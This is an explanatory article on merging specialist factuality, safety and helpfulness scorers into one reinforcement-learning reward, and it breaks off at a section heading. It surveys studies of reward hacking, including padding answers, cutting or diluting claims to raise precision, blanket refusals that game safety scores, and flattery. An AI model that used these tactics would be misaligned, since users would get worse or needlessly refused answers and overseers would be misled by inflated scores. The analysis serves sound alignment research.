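# Combining factuality, safety and helpfulness scorers into one reward, and whether the combination resists gaming

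## How models are trained on scores, and what it means to game one

Companies that build large language models usually finish training them with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates each answer with a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number it is trained to increase is called the reward. The scorer can be another neural network or an ordinary program. Either way, it stands in for something nobody can measure directly for so many answers, such as whether an answer is good.

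A single scorer often has to rate many qualities at once. Some researchers propose using a separate scorer for each quality, such as factuality, safety or helpfulness, and an aggregator (a formula or another model) to combine the scores into one reward. Advocates expect this to make faults easier to locate and the reward harder to game, meaning harder to raise without improving the answers. Whether they are right depends on how the scorers work and how training uses their scores.

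### Three kinds of scorer

The classic scorer in training from human feedback is the reward model: a language model with a small extra output layer that produces one number for a prompt and an answer. To fit it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which of the two is better. They then assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Statisticians know this assumption as the Bradley-Terry model:

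$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs.

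The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out, one can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. A 3 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a 3 on another, or as a 3 from a different reward model. On held-out pairs from a dialogue dataset, the paper's reward models agreed with the human choice roughly 67 to 72% of the time, depending on model size. Some of the mismatch is presumably due to people disagreeing with each other, but that still leaves plenty of room for model error.

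Developers can avoid an arbitrary zero point by labelling answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both approaches. Its helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another language model. Its safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

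A language-model judge needs no fitting. The developer writes instructions, pastes in the answer or answers, and asks an existing model for a verdict. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known prompt that tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Newer setups give the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for the prompt being answered. Lambert says one judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent, while a human preference costs a dollar or more. He describes human data as high-noise and low-bias, and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. This means a judge tends to repeat its verdicts, including its mistakes. One known mistake is a preference for its own writing over that of other models.

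Exact checkers are programs that test an answer against something definite. A policy asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the program on known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. DeepSeek used checkers of this kind for mathematics, coding and logic, and kept neural reward models out of those domains because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. But no such program can decide whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, or whether a reply to a worried patient is kind.

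### From a score to a changed model

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-$n$, which involves no training. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The selected answers still differ from what the model would ordinarily write, and the difference grows with $n$.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, and it can carry a model much further from where it began. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift:

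$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and it is zero when the two match. The factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes this movement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

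Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty limits the damage from the reward model's errors by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but doesn't correct those errors. Developers also want the policy to move away from the reference model where that improves it. In practice the penalty can be weak. DeepSeek set its coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the point from which the penalty measured distance also moved.

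Many recent training runs use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in DeepSeek's case), and the optimizer compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a group of four answers has rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4+0+1+1)/4} \approx 1.22$.

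| Answer | Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.63 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |

Answer B may be decent, but the update doesn't directly raise or lower its probability. If all four answers had scored 6, the group would have provided no training signal.

Suppose the rewards had been 6.02, 6.00, 5.99 and 5.99. The advantages would be exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a near-tie look like a clear win, so a scorer that very slightly favors, say, longer answers can steer the update at full strength whenever the answers are otherwise level. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for a related reason. Lambert notes that this weakens the signal from rare successes, which may be what the policy most needs to learn from. On a hard question where one answer in sixteen is correct, that answer gets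 an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming, which most of the technical literature calls reward hacking, means raising the reward while the quality it is meant to measure falls or stays flat. The term doesn't imply intent. An optimizer searching for higher scores will find both good answers and answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate it for language models. Let $R$ be the proxy reward that training uses and $R^*$ the true reward, and let $J(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ be the averages that the two assign to the answers of a policy $\pi$. The pair of rewards is hackable if some two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

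$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

The proxy reward then ranks those two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, so training that moves the model from the first to the second raises the proxy reward while making the model worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. The reward ranks these two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner, so it is hackable. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it still omits the kitchen. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when just by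 inspecting the reward.

Language models are policies that choose at random among actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. Over a finite set of policies, however, less trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls their definition canonical and notes that it is strict. A proxy fails if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if no training run would ever come near them.

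The theorem also applies to a reward that merges several scores, because the merged reward is still a single reward function. No aggregator can make a reward ungameable unless it produces a perfect ranking. Using several scorers could still make the reversal come later in training or do less harm, and this weaker claim is worth testing.

### The typical curve

When a model games its reward, the reward usually keeps rising throughout training, while true quality rises at first, peaks and then falls.

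The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. They called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and from these they trained smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and watched what the gold model made of the results. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

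$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization raises the score at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the results well when they tested it at 60,000.

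Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher peaks and less decline. In their setup, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given amount of drift, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The gold scores also come from a model, so the curves show departure from that model's scores, and only by analogy departure from human judgment.

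One step in their analysis bears on the case for using several scorers. If a proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking high scorers would partly mean picking lucky ones. If quality and noise had equal variance, only half of each point gained would be real. Quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score, and would never turn downward. Since the gold score did turn downward, such noise cannot be the whole explanation. Either the noise was less well-behaved, or the proxies were wrong in some systematic way that the policies could exploit.

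Later work has found the same curve in quite different setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that with language models as evaluators on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness model, the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

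Users have also seen the effects. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, told a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". He suggests that preference data can reinforce such flattery when it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy.

### What a single number leaves out

DeepSeek's bad run would have looked good if the developers had tracked only the reward. They could see the problem because they also tracked coding results, which the helpfulness score did not cover. This illustrates the first complaint against a single scorer, which is that one number hides trade-offs. If an accurate but curt answer and a charming but false one both score 6, the average score will not change when a policy drifts from the first kind to the second.

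The second complaint is that the score does not show why an answer did well. A preference pair records which answer won but not why, so a reward model has to infer whether the winner was more truthful, more polite or merely longer, and its output does not show which it inferred. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes both complaints. It argues that conventional reward models struggle to optimize factuality, helpfulness and safety together and offer "limited transparency into why a score is assigned", and it proposes a team of specialist evaluators instead.

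## The proposal: specialist scorers and an aggregator

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* calls its team of evaluators Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). Researchers were already training language models against several separate scores in 2022, and some of those earlier projects tested the idea more thoroughly than CRM does.

### Forerunners

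*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot. The team trained two kinds of reward model separately. The first kind learned from people's choices between answers, and the second estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken a given rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", from a set of 23. To collect data for the second kind, the team showed raters one rule at a time and asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it.

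For reinforcement learning, the team summed the preference score, the average of the rule scores, and programmed rewards for valid and concise answers. The preference and rule models produced scores in different ranges, so the team first rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation.

Training on the preference score alone made people like the answers much more, but it also made the chatbot break rules more often. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and they were lowest when the training conversations also included attempts to provoke bad behavior. When raters tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It did no better than before on five rules, including those against medical advice and insults. One reason Glaese and colleagues suggest is that many of the people comparing answers had never worked on the rules and may have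 unknowingly picked answers that broke them. If so, the preference score would have rewarded some of the violations that the rule score penalized.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate small scorer for each of three types of error, using answers to factual questions in which workers had marked the faulty parts. The relevance scorer rates each clause or short sentence, the factuality scorer checks each sentence against supplied passages, and the completeness scorer rates the whole answer. The reward is a weighted sum of their scores, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

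The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers in its first sentence that it takes longer, then correctly states in its second, as the reason, that water boils at a lower temperature there.

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water takes longer to boil at altitude | +0.3 | −0.5 | |
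| It boils at a lower temperature there | +0.3 | +0.5 | |
| Whole answer | | | +0.3 |

The total is 0.9, and correcting the first sentence would raise it to 1.9. Each score is given at the end of the part it covers, so the optimizer can penalize the false sentence specifically. In the same example, a single preference model gives the whole answer −0.35, with no indication of why.

People rated the resulting policy better than one trained on a single preference score in 30.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%, with the rest tied. It also made fewer errors of each kind. This may be partly because narrower questions are easier to answer consistently. The completeness scorer matched human judgments on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference scorer.

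Wu and colleagues then removed one scorer at a time and retrained the policy:

| Scorers in the reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance scorer, the policy copied long stretches of the supplied passages, and its completeness score nearly tripled. Without the factuality scorer, it gave short, direct answers and made many of them up. This is good evidence that one specialist scorer can curb excesses that another would reward. It doesn't show what happens when a policy finds answers that fool a scorer still in the reward, because the same three scorers produced the numbers in the table.

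The results were also sensitive to the weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average answer length from 75 to 110 and the factuality score from 0.760 to 0.860, but reduced the relevance score from 0.637 to 0.425.

The third forerunner produces all the scores with one network. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presented ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter language model with an output layer that predicts 19 ratings, including correctness, safety and verbosity. A second, much smaller network sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt.

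Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on the benchmark from *RewardBench* (2024), which contains pairs of answers, one marked as better, and measures how often a scorer gives that one the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. ArmoRM got 89.0, against 83.6 for a single-score reward model built on the same base model. ArmoRM was clearly better at judging finished answers, but Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against it, so the result doesn't show whether it resists gaming. They also found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity and had to correct for it, which shows that scores with different names can still measure much the same thing.

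Researchers still study ArmoRM as an example of this design. *reward-lens* (2026) compares it with a single-score model by tracing how far through each network's layers a preference between two answers forms. In the single-score model, the preference formed around 90% of the way through, whatever quality was being judged. In ArmoRM it formed earlier on average, and the point at which it formed varied much more from pair to pair.

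### Panels, ensembles, rubrics and mixtures of experts

These designs are easy to confuse because they all turn several judgments into one number. They differ in what each judgment is about and how many models make the judgments.

Advocates of specialist scorers propose a panel, in which each model rates a different quality. In an ensemble, several models rate the same quality, and averaging their scores is meant to cancel their separate errors. A rubric is a checklist that a single judge works through. A mixture-of-experts reward model, in ArmoRM's sense, is one network with several outputs and a mechanism that weights them according to the prompt.

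The table below applies each design to the answer about boiling water. The panel's scores come from Wu and colleagues, and the other rows use made-up numbers on their own scales.

| Design | Scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: three models, one quality each | Relevance +0.6, factuality 0, completeness +0.3 | Sum: 0.9 |
| Ensemble: three models, all rating overall quality | −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 | Mean: −0.3 |
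| Rubric: one judge with a checklist | Says water boils sooner (5 points): no. Mentions the lower boiling point (3 points): yes. Stays on the question (2 points): yes | 5 out of 10 |
| Mixture of experts: one network with weighted outputs | Correctness 0.2 × 0.7, helpfulness 0.5 × 0.2, safety 1.0 × 0.1 | Sum: 0.34 |

If the panel's factuality scorer misses the false sentence, the reward rises from 0.9 to 1.9. The relevance and completeness scores don't offset the mistake, because those scorers don't check facts. In an ensemble, two other models rate the same thing and may dilute one model's error. A panel doesn't get this protection just by having several members. Developers could combine the two designs by using, say, three factuality scorers and three safety scorers, but this would take more compute.

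A rubric also produces separate verdicts, but the same judge makes them all. If that judge has wrongly learned that water takes longer to boil on a mountain, it may misjudge the most important rubric item, however carefully the developer wrote it. ArmoRM has a similar dependence, since its 19 outputs share every network layer except the last.

Real systems often mix these designs. Sparrow had separate preference and rule models, as in a panel, but its rule model was a single classifier that checked one rule at a time, which is close to a rubric.

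### How CRM works

Pei Yang and seven colleagues posted the first version of their paper on CRM in November 2025 and the fourth in January 2026. AAAI's *WMAC 2026* (2025) lists it among the talks at a one-day program on cooperation between language-model agents. The program was part of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Singapore in January 2026. It used double-blind peer review, but acceptance doesn't count as formal publication. An earlier paper, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), uses the name Collaborative Reward Modeling for a different method.

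Yang and colleagues introduce CRM as a panel of language-model evaluators. One might check factual correctness and reasoning, for example, and another helpfulness and coherence. The four agents they go on to name have rather different jobs:

- The Data Optimizer measures how efficient and varied the policy's answers are, and penalizes redundant reasoning.
- The Quality Assessor judges whether the intermediate steps are accurate, factually consistent and logical.
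- The Data Synthesizer adds altered examples and outside knowledge to the training material.
- The Data Analyzer monitors the statistics of the rewards for signs that training is becoming unstable.

Of these, the Quality Assessor is closest to a specialist factuality scorer. The Data Synthesizer and Data Analyzer mainly work on the training process, though their output can feed into the reward. None of the four is dedicated to safety.

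CRM also has two global evaluators that rate an answer as a whole. A ranker gives an overall preference score, and a similarity scorer compares the answer with a reference answer. In simplified notation, the paper first gives the training objective as

$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}[F(S)], \qquad S = a\,s_{\text{rank}} + b\,s_{\text{sim}} + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

where $s_{\text{rank}}$ and $s_{\text{sim}}$ are the two global scores, $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the agents' scores, $a$, $b$ and the $w$'s are weights, and $F$ is the aggregator. $S$ is already a sum, so by the time the aggregator receives it, the separate scores have gone. All that $F$ can do here is rescale one number.

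A second formula gives the actual components, each with its own weight $v$:

$$C = v_1 \cdot \text{accuracy} + v_2 \cdot \text{similarity} + v_3 \cdot \text{format} + v_4 \cdot \text{steps} - v_5 \cdot \text{repetition}$$

For the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20, the accuracy term uses an exact checker to test whether the policy's final answer is mathematically equivalent to 77. For the similarity term, a small language model turns the policy's answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. This score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. A solution that follows the reference closely but ends in 78 would fail the accuracy check but probably still score well on similarity.

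The format term checks that the reasoning and the final answer are each inside the required tags. The steps term rewards explanations organized into steps, and the repetition term penalizes repeated phrases and loops. The paper also describes a version of the accuracy reward that depends on length, but neither that version nor the ranker appears in the formula.

This differs a good deal from the panel in the introduction. Accuracy on a math problem is a kind of factuality, but the formula has no term for safety and rewards helpfulness only through tidy, correct and non-repetitive writing. At least three of the five terms need only a program or a small text encoder, not a language-model judge. That may well be an advantage for math, but it makes CRM a poor test of whether specialist judges can handle qualities that no program can check.

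The last step merges $C$ with a set of "enhanced" rewards, $E$, which include the correctness of individual steps and the agreement among agents:

$$r = G(C, E)$$

Yang and colleagues call $G$ a "non-linear fusion operator" but give no equation or procedure for it, and they don't report the weights. The choice of operator could matter a lot. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying them would give 0.09, while taking the larger would give 0.9. Without knowing the operator, readers can't work out how much one bad score lowers the combined score, or reproduce the method exactly from the paper.

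### What the experiment found

Yang and colleagues tested CRM on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small Alibaba language model with about 494 million parameters. They trained it on 3,800 problems from the math dataset NuminaMath-TIR. The two-agent version used the Data Analyzer and Data Optimizer, the three-agent version added the Quality Assessor, and the four-agent version added the Data Synthesizer. Each version had a main variant that used ranking and another that used embedding similarity.

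The paper reports using GRPO throughout, but its equations include a value model, a second network that predicts rewards, which GRPO does not use. One row in the results table, labelled only with the method's name, has the same numbers whichever agents it is listed with, so it probably shows plain GRPO without agents.

| Training | GSM8K | Math | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
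| None | 0.08% | 0.139 | 0.193 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.598 |
| Plain GRPO | 19.64% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.659 |
| Ranking, 2 agents | 22.16% | 0.136 | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.566 | 0.423 |
| Ranking, 3 agents | 22.87% | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.567 | 0.538 | 0.398 |
| Ranking, 4 agents | 29.87% | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.568 | 0.527 | 0.610 |
| Similarity, 2 agents | 22.33% | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.561 | 0.536 | 0.567 |
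| Similarity, 3 agents | 23.15% | 0.141 | 0.199 | 0.532 | 0.570 | 0.637 |
| Similarity, 4 agents | 27.60% | 0.152 | 0.179 | 0.557 | 0.573 | 0.578 |

The GSM8K results are the strongest evidence for CRM. All six versions beat plain GRPO on these grade-school math problems, and the four-agent version of the main variant beats it by ten points.

The starting score of 0.08% is suspicious, though. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the untrained model was marked correct on about one. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model math scores of about 24 and 26 out of 100 in two other sets of tests. Most likely, the model could solve some of the problems but didn't put its answers in the required format. Much of the jump to 19.64% may then reflect learning the format.

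Adding the Quality Assessor raised the main variant's score by 0.7 points, or about nine problems, which chance alone could easily produce. Adding the Data Synthesizer raised it by seven points, but that agent supplies altered examples and outside knowledge, so the gain may have come from richer training material rather than a better reward. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, plain GRPO with the same extra material.

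The last four columns use the categories of the established RewardBench, though Yang and colleagues also give that name to their own benchmark and training suite. On Reasoning, all six versions score below plain GRPO, and the main variant with three agents falls from 0.659 to 0.398. On Safety, the main variant's score falls as agents are added, from 0.566 to 0.538 to 0.527, and the last two scores are below plain GRPO's 0.553. The similarity variant's score rises instead and ends slightly above plain GRPO's. The Safety differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much of them is noise.

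The Chat scores are strange for every version, including the untrained model. A score of 0.19 means choosing the worse answer about four times out of five. Small models can do badly here: *RewardBench* lists 35.5% for an older Qwen model of similar size. Still, results this far below chance are a weak basis for saying that CRM preserved the quality of conversation. RewardBench also measures how well a model judges other answers, so a policy's score in the Safety category could rise or fall without any change in how safe its own answers are.

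The paper's discussion doesn't match its table. The discussion reports that adding the third agent raised the main variant's Reasoning score from 0.639 to 0.689, but the table shows a fall from 0.423 to 0.398. For the four-agent version of that variant, the discussion gives 0.690 on Reasoning and 27.60% on GSM8K, while the table gives 0.610 and 29.87%. The discussion also describes ranking as consistently better than similarity, although similarity scores higher on GSM8K with two agents and with three.

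### The untested claims

Yang and colleagues present CRM as more robust and easier to interpret than a single reward model, but their experiment tests neither claim. To test resistance to gaming, they would need to track both the reward and an independent measure of quality during training, and check whether the two diverged later or less than with a single scorer. The paper reports only final scores. To test interpretability, they would need to compare how well people find faults when they can see the separate scores and when they can't.

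Higher accuracy on GSM8K is a real improvement in the policy. But CRM's reward includes a program that checks the final answer, and such a program is hard to fool on math problems whatever else is in the reward. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the protection against gaming comes from this check and how much, if any, comes from having several evaluators.

Newer work comes closer to the combination that CRM's introduction describes. *A$^2$Safe* (2026), on answering questions about images, scores each response with

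$$J = w_c R_{\text{cor}} + w_s R_{\text{safe}} + w_h R_{\text{help}} - \lambda_o R_{\text{over}} - \lambda_g R_{\text{ung}} - \lambda_e C$$

The first three terms reward correctness, safety and helpfulness. The others penalize needless restriction on harmless requests, claims the evidence doesn't support, and the amount of computation used. The penalty for needless restriction is sensible, because a policy could otherwise raise its safety score by refusing too much. But the method uses one fixed judge for correctness, helpfulness and grounding, with exact checks where possible, so several terms depend on the same model, as in a rubric.

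*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses two scores that draw on more clearly separate sources of information, in a system that looks up documents before answering. One score measures how much the answer overlaps with a reference answer. The other comes from a critic, kept fixed during training, that uses signals inside the model's attention layers to estimate the risk that the answer is made up. A wrong answer that shares many words with the reference could still lose points if the critic estimates a high risk.

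## How each scorer is gamed alone, and the case that the others prevent it

Every design from Sparrow to CRM relies on one scorer to penalize what another would reward. How well that works depends on how a policy raises each score when that score is the whole reward.

### Factuality

Factuality scorers first use a language model to split an answer into separate claims, because no program can check a page of prose the way it checks a sum. A search engine then finds evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The score, which researchers call factual precision, is the share of claims with support.

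The answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford" makes four claims. The last is false, so the answer scores 0.75. A policy could raise the score by learning where Curie taught. It could also cut the answer to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", which scores 1, or keep the mistake and add eight true statements about Warsaw, which scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

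Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran into both tricks in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and used a checker called VeriScore, which they sped up from two minutes per answer to under five seconds for use during training. They first had the model write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest precision. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, partly because the model said less. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

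The second trick appeared in early reinforcement learning runs. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision even though it never mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation, which is what he is best known for.

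Choosing answers of similar length doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within 10% of each other in length. Its precision reached 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Safety

A safety scorer estimates how likely an answer is to do harm, given the request. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is harmless whatever the request, so a policy trained on this score alone can score well by refusing every request. Developers can penalize refusals of harmless requests, but the effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

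Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can go wrong with questions about images. Their simplest reward uses a label that marks each question as risky, benign or ambiguous:

| Question | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The policy isn't given the label. If it assigns a question probability $p$ of being risky rather than benign, refusing scores $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ on average and answering scores the negative of that, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third. In the main training set, 234 of the 649 questions (36%) were risky, so a policy that refused everything would average about +0.12 on this part of the reward, and one that answered everything would average about −0.12. The reward also deducts 0.01 points per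 word, so a 100-word answer loses a full point and a one-line refusal loses almost nothing.

The reward identifies refusals by searching for eleven phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "unable to", so an answer that began "I'm sorry to hear that" and then explained how to do the risky thing would count as a refusal and earn +3.

After the smallest policy was trained on this reward, a much larger model judged 42.6% of its answers to be gaming, using criteria that included needless refusals, stock apologies and generic replies. The figure was 48.1% when the training data and test questions also included ambiguous cases. Larger policies did better, but even for the policy with 32 billion parameters, the judge rated 54.9% of answers lower than the ones that policy gave before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the point values lopsided, so these rates don't measure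 how often ordinary safety scorers fail. But the experiment shows that a policy can learn to over-refuse even when the scorer has the correct risk label for every question.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness scorers are usually reward models or language-model judges, and their developers have to decide how they should treat harmful answers. A helpfulness scorer that marks down dangerous answers becomes partly a second safety scorer. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains models that read both images and text, uses explicit instructions to separate helpfulness from safety. GPT-4o compares the answers, and its guide excludes "any safety concerns, moral responsibility, or efforts to discourage harmful behavior" from helpfulness ratings. On the helpfulness scale of 0 to 3, a detailed, well-organized answer should get a relatively high rating even if it raises ethical concerns,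 and a bare refusal should get 0. GPT-4o rates harmlessness separately, from −3 to 3.

Under this guide, clear instructions for breaking into a neighbor's house could earn 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. Because each score is specialized, the burglary is supposed to lower only the harmlessness score. Training on helpfulness alone can make a model much less safe, but it doesn't always do so. When Ji and colleagues trained the model LLaVA-1.5 this way, the judge found its answers safer than the original model's in just 23.5% of comparisons on their own test set. The same training barely changed the safety of the newer LLaVA-1.6, whose answers were judged safer in 49.4% of comparisons.

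Under the guide, padding can also raise the helpfulness score. The guide tells the judge not to let length influence the ratings, but it gives 0 for helpfulness to answers that lack depth and detail. In one published example, a user asks how to bypass the security measures shown in a picture. The original model briefly mentions phishing and malware. The trained model gives a numbered list of tips on strong passwords and software updates, which the accompanying explanation calls more helpful "even though it does not directly address the user's question". Setting harm aside, only the short reply answered the question, so the list was presumably rated more helpful because it looked thorough.

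Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured padding in *Eat Your Precision* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that the answer covered. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, while the answers became nearly four times as long. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Its ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 4.83 to 5.34 for completeness, but fell from 5.58 to 1.14 for conciseness and from 4.90 to 3.77 for factual correctness.

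One question was whether allergies cause coughing. The trained model gave a reasonable answer, wished the user well and signed off as "Qwen". It then added a note and signed off again, gave a more detailed version and signed off a third time, and was partway through a guide to medication where the published text ends. Each new attempt was another chance to cover a rubric item, and the model was not penalized for repeating itself.

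Flattery can also raise helpfulness scores if the human or model raters respond well to it, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggested. It is particularly hard for a panel of specialized scorers to catch, because a phrase like "What a thoughtful question" contains no claim for a factuality scorer to check and nothing for a safety scorer to flag.

### The argument for resistance

Put side by side, these tricks suggest why several scorers might be harder to game than one. A blanket refusal does well on safety and badly on helpfulness. A page of facts about immigration law does well on factuality, but it should do badly on relevance. If the reward contains both scores, the policy has to find an answer that does well on both, and the easiest such answer may simply be a good one. For this to work in general, four things have to be true:

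1. A trick that raises one score lowers another.
2. Every quality that matters has a scorer.
3. The aggregator lets a low score count.
4. The scorers do not err on the same outputs.

If any one of the four premises fails, the policy can game the combined reward. Without premise 1, it can use a trick that no other scorer penalizes. Without premise 2, it can sacrifice a quality that isn't in the reward. Premise 3 fails if a high score elsewhere makes up for the low one, and premise 4 fails if the scorer that should have penalized the trick makes the same mistake as the scorer that rewarded it. Even if all four hold, a trick can still raise the reward if it gains more points than it loses.

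### Do tricks that raise one score lower another?

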